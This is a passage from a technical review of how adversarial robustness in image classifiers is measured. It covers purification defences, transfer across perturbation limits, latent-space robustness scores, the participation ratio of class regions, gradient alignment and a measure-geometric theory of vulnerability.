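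Croce and colleagues also separated the effects of optimisation and randomness for one purifier, the one that uses a collection of other images. Its accuracy under attack was 58.4%, which fell to 56.4% when its random numbers were fixed. Its classifier alone scored 59.4%. Randomness therefore offset part of the harm from the purifier's optimisation.

It also helps to repeat a comparison with several classifiers. One defence in the same study nudges each image to raise the loss summed over all classes, on the theory that wrong predictions are easier to change than correct ones. Under attacks transferred from the classifiers alone, three classifiers appeared to gain 2.9, 6.3 and 9.1 points, with the weakest gaining most. Under the worst of the attacks tried, the changes were −2.0, 0.0 and +0.2 points.

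### Does the gain extend to other perturbations?

Manifold methods are often said to make networks robust to unanticipated perturbations. Testing at the perturbation limit used in training can't confirm this, because a network may still fail against the same kind of perturbation at a different size. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) finds that robustness learned at one limit carries over poorly to others. Training at a larger limit reduces accuracy on unaltered images and under weak attacks, while training at a smaller one leaves the network vulnerable to strong attacks.

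According to *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, changing only the training limit can let ordinary adversarial training match the trade-offs of specially designed losses such as TRADES. A fair comparison therefore includes ordinary adversarial training at several limits, like the 16/255 run of Lau and colleagues.

Researchers also vary the kind of perturbation. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests networks on 23 types of input, including unaltered images, adversarial perturbations in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and common corruptions. The paper cautions that all the corruptions are synthetic. Earlier work found that for networks trained from scratch, resistance to synthetic corruptions is only weakly correlated with resistance to natural changes in the data, such as photographs from a new source.

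The choice of perturbations can decide which method looks better. In the comparisons in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, purifiers did better against unfamiliar kinds of perturbation, while adversarially trained networks did better against new attacks of the kind they trained on. But the purifier DiffPure failed almost completely against the smooth changes that Kassis and colleagues tried, which were just as unfamiliar to it.

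Averaging accuracy over perturbation types can hide a weakness like this, since an attacker will choose whichever type works. If two attacks each fool a network on 20% of images, its accuracy against an attacker who can use both is 80% if they fool the same images and 60% if they fool different ones. To avoid this problem, an evaluation can count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

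### Measuring robustness in latent space

Some researchers measure robustness to natural changes directly by searching a generative model's latent space. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, encode an image as a list *l* of *n* numbers, then look for the smallest change Δ to the code that makes the classifier *f* wrong:

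$$\min_{\Delta}\;\frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{\sqrt n}\quad\text{subject to}\quad f\!\left(D\!\left(\frac{l}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}}+\Delta\right)\right)\neq y$$

*D* is the decoder that turns a code into an image, *y* is the correct label, and ε is a noise level, not an attack limit. Dividing by √(1+ε²) shortens the code before the search, by 11% when ε is 0.5. Without this step, the search would tend to produce codes longer than those the decoder saw in training, and these often decode into strange images. Dividing by √*n* scales the results so that a typical code has length 1. The network's latent score is the smallest change, averaged over many images.

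They trained five small networks on each of three datasets. The table shows results for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs from which the networks predicted gender. The pixel score is the average smallest ℓ2 change to the pixels that causes an error, also rescaled by image size.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Pixel score | Latent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the data | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.0801 |
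| Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.0972 |
| With shifted and similarly altered images | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.0914 |
| With noisy images | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.0957 |
| With both | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.0828 |

Training on noisy images more than tripled the pixel score but slightly lowered the latent score. Across the five networks, the latent score has a correlation of 0.97 with ordinary accuracy and 0.02 with the pixel score. Buzhinsky and colleagues likewise found no positive association between latent and pixel robustness on LSUN, where the networks classified images as bedrooms or church exteriors.

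The two kinds of robustness did correlate on MNIST. However, the latent changes needed there were large enough to reach codes the generator had never learned to decode, so this result may be weak evidence about natural digits.

The evidence is limited because it comes from only five networks per dataset, each with about 300,000 parameters, and the robust networks had trained on random noise rather than PGD examples. But the result agrees with Stutz and colleagues' finding that on-manifold robustness is closely tied to generalisation. A good latent score therefore can't replace testing with a pixel attack, and a method that improves only the latent score has probably made the network more accurate.

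Pixel robustness did affect how much the pixels changed when a network was fooled. Latent changes of similar size fooled both the noise-trained and the ordinary networks, but those that fooled the noise-trained networks altered the pixels more and were more visible.

### Why latent scores depend on the generator

A latent score measures distance in coordinates that the generator's training happened to produce. Even two perfect generators can give different distances between the same images. Suppose codes consist of two numbers drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Rotating each code around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin does not change this distribution. A generator that applies this twist before decoding produces exactly the same distribution of images as the original, but the distances between the images' codes can differ.

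The distances between the images' codes can still be very different. Suppose two images have codes in the same direction from the origin, at distances 1 and 1.1, which puts them 0.1 apart. If the twist turns one code 90° further than the other, they end up about 1.5 apart. A classifier whose boundary passes between the two images would look fragile with one generator and much more robust with the other.

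Real generators also make errors. In the CelebA experiments, about half of the smallest latent changes found with ε = 0.5 contained visible artefacts, so some of the "natural" adversarial examples were generator mistakes. Buzhinsky and colleagues used a different type of generator for MNIST than for the other two datasets, which makes comparisons between datasets harder to interpret.

The results also depend on which images the search starts from. On LSUN, with latent changes of up to 0.1 and a search that started from newly generated images, the network trained for one pass withstood the changes 21.2% of the time, and the network trained with both noise and altered images 10.5%. When the search started from reconstructions of real photographs, the figures were 36.3% and 40.2%, so the second network did better. Both tests used the same generator, but its new images were of lower quality than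 its reconstructions.

A model trained with a generator has an advantage when it is tested with the same one, because it can learn that generator's peculiarities. Testing it with a separately trained generator of a different type would show how much of the gain remains. The tests of DAT on prompts written by a diffusion model raise the same issue for language models.

### How large are the regions that a network assigns to a class?

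Other measures assess the classifier directly, without a generator. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli) considers all the images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. If this set extends in far more directions than natural images of the class do, it must contain a huge number of images that people would not recognise.

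To sample the region, they start from an image of random noise and change its pixels to increase the network's confidence in the class, stopping when it passes 90%. They repeat this up to a million times and calculate how much the results vary in each direction. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along perpendicular directions, the participation ratio is

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

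If the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3²/3 = 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, it is 6²/18 = 2, because one direction dominates. The ratio is about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for natural images. It was generally lower in the more robust of the 18 networks tested.

The participation ratio measures how evenly the images spread out, and it can be far lower than the region's ordinary dimension. If a network is more than 90% confident about an image, it is also more than 90% confident about every image close enough to it, so the region always has the full 3,072 dimensions. Suppose the region has a variance of 1 in 20 directions and 0.001 in the other 3,052. Its participation ratio is then about 27, even though its standard deviation in each of those 3,052 directions is about 8/255. A robust network has to accept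 perturbed images, so its region needs some thickness in every direction, but the ratio can still be low.

A more serious problem is that sampling by gradient ascent starts from random noise, which already has a high participation ratio. By the formula above, a million noise images have a ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the 3,060 found for the ordinary network. This makes sense if a tiny change to any noise image is enough to make the network confident, as one would expect of a network with no robustness. In a robust network, the search has to change the image much more, so the results depend less on the starting noise and the ratio falls.

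The participation ratio and robust accuracy may thus both largely measure how far an image has to move before the network changes its answer. If so, their correlation is not evidence that a large class region causes adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues also report that the search travels further in networks with lower ratios, which is consistent with both this explanation and their own.

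The confidence threshold may add to the correlation. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about the CIFAR-10 test images they get right, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. A 90% threshold is therefore much harder for a robust network to reach, so the search has to go further. Setting each network's threshold according to its confidence in natural images would remove this difference.

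Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They searched for images that matched phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of meaningless letters. In both cases, the region of matching images had a participation ratio above 135,000, out of 150,528 possible dimensions. They take this as a sign that the model's concepts fit human ones poorly, but it could also mean that the participation ratio doesn't measure concepts well. The search required a similarity of 0.6 between image and text, while natural images typically reach only about 0.3 for simple descriptions, so the regions probably contained few real photographs.

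They support the causal claim with a toy model in which the class region is a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in *D*-dimensional space. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the average squared distance from a random image. For *D* = 3,072, they find that this squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The trend fits their claim, but an attack limited to 8/255 can cover a squared distance of only 3. Successful attacks must therefore depend on something the toy model leaves out, such as the position of the natural images relative to the boundary.

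The individual networks don't all fit a simple rule either. One with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class, so a network can become fairly robust while some of its class regions remain almost as spread out as noise. Another, with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, had much lower ratios of 80 to 140 for deer, dogs and horses. Some samples from those regions looked like the right animal, although the search had started from noise.

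Those recognisable samples suggest that very robust networks learn something about the shape of natural images. But they don't seem to learn much of it, because even for the most robust networks, the main directions in which the class regions vary matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance. A lower participation ratio therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the data manifold.

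The sample of networks also has gaps. Salvatore and colleagues avoided networks that rely on gradient masking, because the search would have needed far more computation, and the search failed for one class in each of two networks, including the most robust one. They repeated the main analysis on ImageNet with seven groups of robust models and found a similar downward trend.

### Do aligned gradients make a network robust?

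If off-manifold changes cause most adversarial examples, a robust network's gradient should point along the manifold. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, turned this idea into a measure, which they also used as a training objective. For a gradient *g*, with part *g*∥ along the manifold, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\alpha\,\frac{\|g\|}{\|g_\parallel\|}\Big]$$

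*L* is the usual classification loss, and α controls how much weight alignment gets. The ratio is 1 when the gradient lies entirely along the manifold, and grows as the gradient turns away from it. For example, if the manifold runs horizontally in the plane, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and a horizontal part of 3, so the ratio is about 1.67.

The measure requires a known manifold, so the researchers created one by replacing each MNIST image with an approximation built from 28 principal components, which put the whole dataset on a flat surface. They then trained a small network in four ways: with the alignment term, with adversarial training, with both, and with neither.

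The alignment term made the network slightly more robust to the single-step fast gradient sign method. Against PGD, the improvement was too small for Bell and colleagues to call the network robust. Adversarial training helped much more against both attacks. It also aligned the gradients almost as well as the alignment term did, although it used no information about the manifold. Combining the two gave the best result against the single-step attack but no similar gain against PGD.

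This experiment is close to a causal test, and it suggests that alignment is mostly a consequence of robustness. The ratio also omits much of what matters to an attacker. Multiplying the gradient by 100 doesn't change the ratio, although it can make the network far more sensitive. The ratio also describes the gradient only at the original image, and the gradient may point in a different direction after one step. That would explain why alignment helped a little against single-step attacks and hardly at all against attacks with many steps.

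Bell and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no manifold. An image's persistence is the largest amount of random noise at which at least 70% of noisy copies keep its label. For VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, persistence averaged 0.0146 for natural images and 0.0011 for adversarial ones, so the adversarial images lay in much thinner regions. In the simplest MNIST networks, however, adversarial images were more persistent than natural ones, because an attack had to change the image so much that it ended up deep inside the other class. Low persistence therefore indicates only one kind of adversarial example and doesn't measure how robust a network is.

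### How vulnerability grows with the attack limit

All of these measures reduce robustness to one number. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) argues that this discards important structure. The theory gives each point *x* on the data manifold an escape energy φ(*x*), the size of the smallest perturbation that takes it to the decision boundary. The vulnerable mass at limit δ is the share of natural data whose escape energy is at most δ. For data that the network initially classifies correctly, robust accuracy at 8/255 is one minus the vulnerable mass at that limit, so it gives only one point on the curve of vulnerable mass against δ.

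Huang proves how the curve behaves when the limit rises slightly, from δ to δ + *t*. Under certain regularity conditions, each part of the manifold adds newly vulnerable data in proportion to

$$t^{(m-d)/\beta}$$

Here *m* is the manifold's dimension, and *d* is the number of directions along it in which the escape energy stays the same. The exponent β describes how the escape energy rises in the remaining directions. It rises in proportion to distance when β = 1 and to the square of distance when β = 2.

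If vulnerability on a two-dimensional sheet spreads from a straight line, then *d* = 1 and β = 1, and doubling *t* doubles the newly vulnerable area. If it spreads from a single point, then *d* = 0, and doubling *t* quadruples the area. On a 20-dimensional manifold, vulnerability that spreads from a single point would grow about a millionfold with each doubling of *t*, so a weakness could go from undetectable to widespread over a small range of limits.

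Two networks with the same score at one limit can therefore behave very differently at others. Suppose both are vulnerable on 30% of images at 8/255, but one network's vulnerable share is proportional to the limit and the other's is proportional to the square of the limit. At 4/255 the shares would be 15% and 7.5%, but at 12/255 they would be 45% and 67.5%. Measuring robust accuracy at several limits would reveal the difference with little extra work.

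The theory also separates a network's actual vulnerability from an attack's ability to find it. An attack tries to lower its own loss, and Huang shows that it makes progress only to the extent that doing so also reduces the remaining distance to the boundary. Gradient masking occurs when lowering the loss doesn't reduce that distance. This description is useful, but it doesn't offer a new way to detect masking, because nobody can calculate the true distance to the boundary for a large network.

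Huang develops the theory without experiments, and its conditions are hard to check for real images. The curve also doesn't determine the manifold's dimension, since different combinations of *m*, *d* and β give the same exponent. A change in the curve after training could therefore show that vulnerability had changed form, but not that manifold information was responsible.

### What a known manifold can show

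Datasets such as PLANES, FONTS and OM-ImageNet avoid much of this uncertainty because their creators know the manifold exactly. Researchers can measure how far an attack moves an example off the manifold, and they can change the codimension without changing the data. They can also replace the manifold information given to a method with a surface of the same dimension in the wrong place.

These datasets are particularly useful when a method fails. If latent training on real photographs doesn't make a network robust to pixel attacks, an inaccurate generator could be the cause. That can't explain the same failure on OM-ImageNet, where the generator is exact. Likewise, an inaccurate estimate of the manifold can't explain the small gain from aligned gradients in Bell and colleagues' experiment.

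Success on such a dataset is harder to interpret because nobody knows whether photographs lie on a surface comparable to that of FONTS. Stutz and colleagues' weaker results on Fashion-MNIST also suggest that a method may depend on having the exact manifold.

Building a dataset around a known manifold can also remove the difficulty that makes real images vulnerable. When Bell and colleagues reduced MNIST to 28 components, they discarded fine detail, and a simple network's accuracy was only 92%. Every direction off the new surface was useless for classification, so a network could ignore those directions without losing accuracy. The CIFAR-10 experiment of Li, Cheng and colleagues indicated that small-scale detail in photographs helps to identify the class, so ignoring it reduces accuracy.
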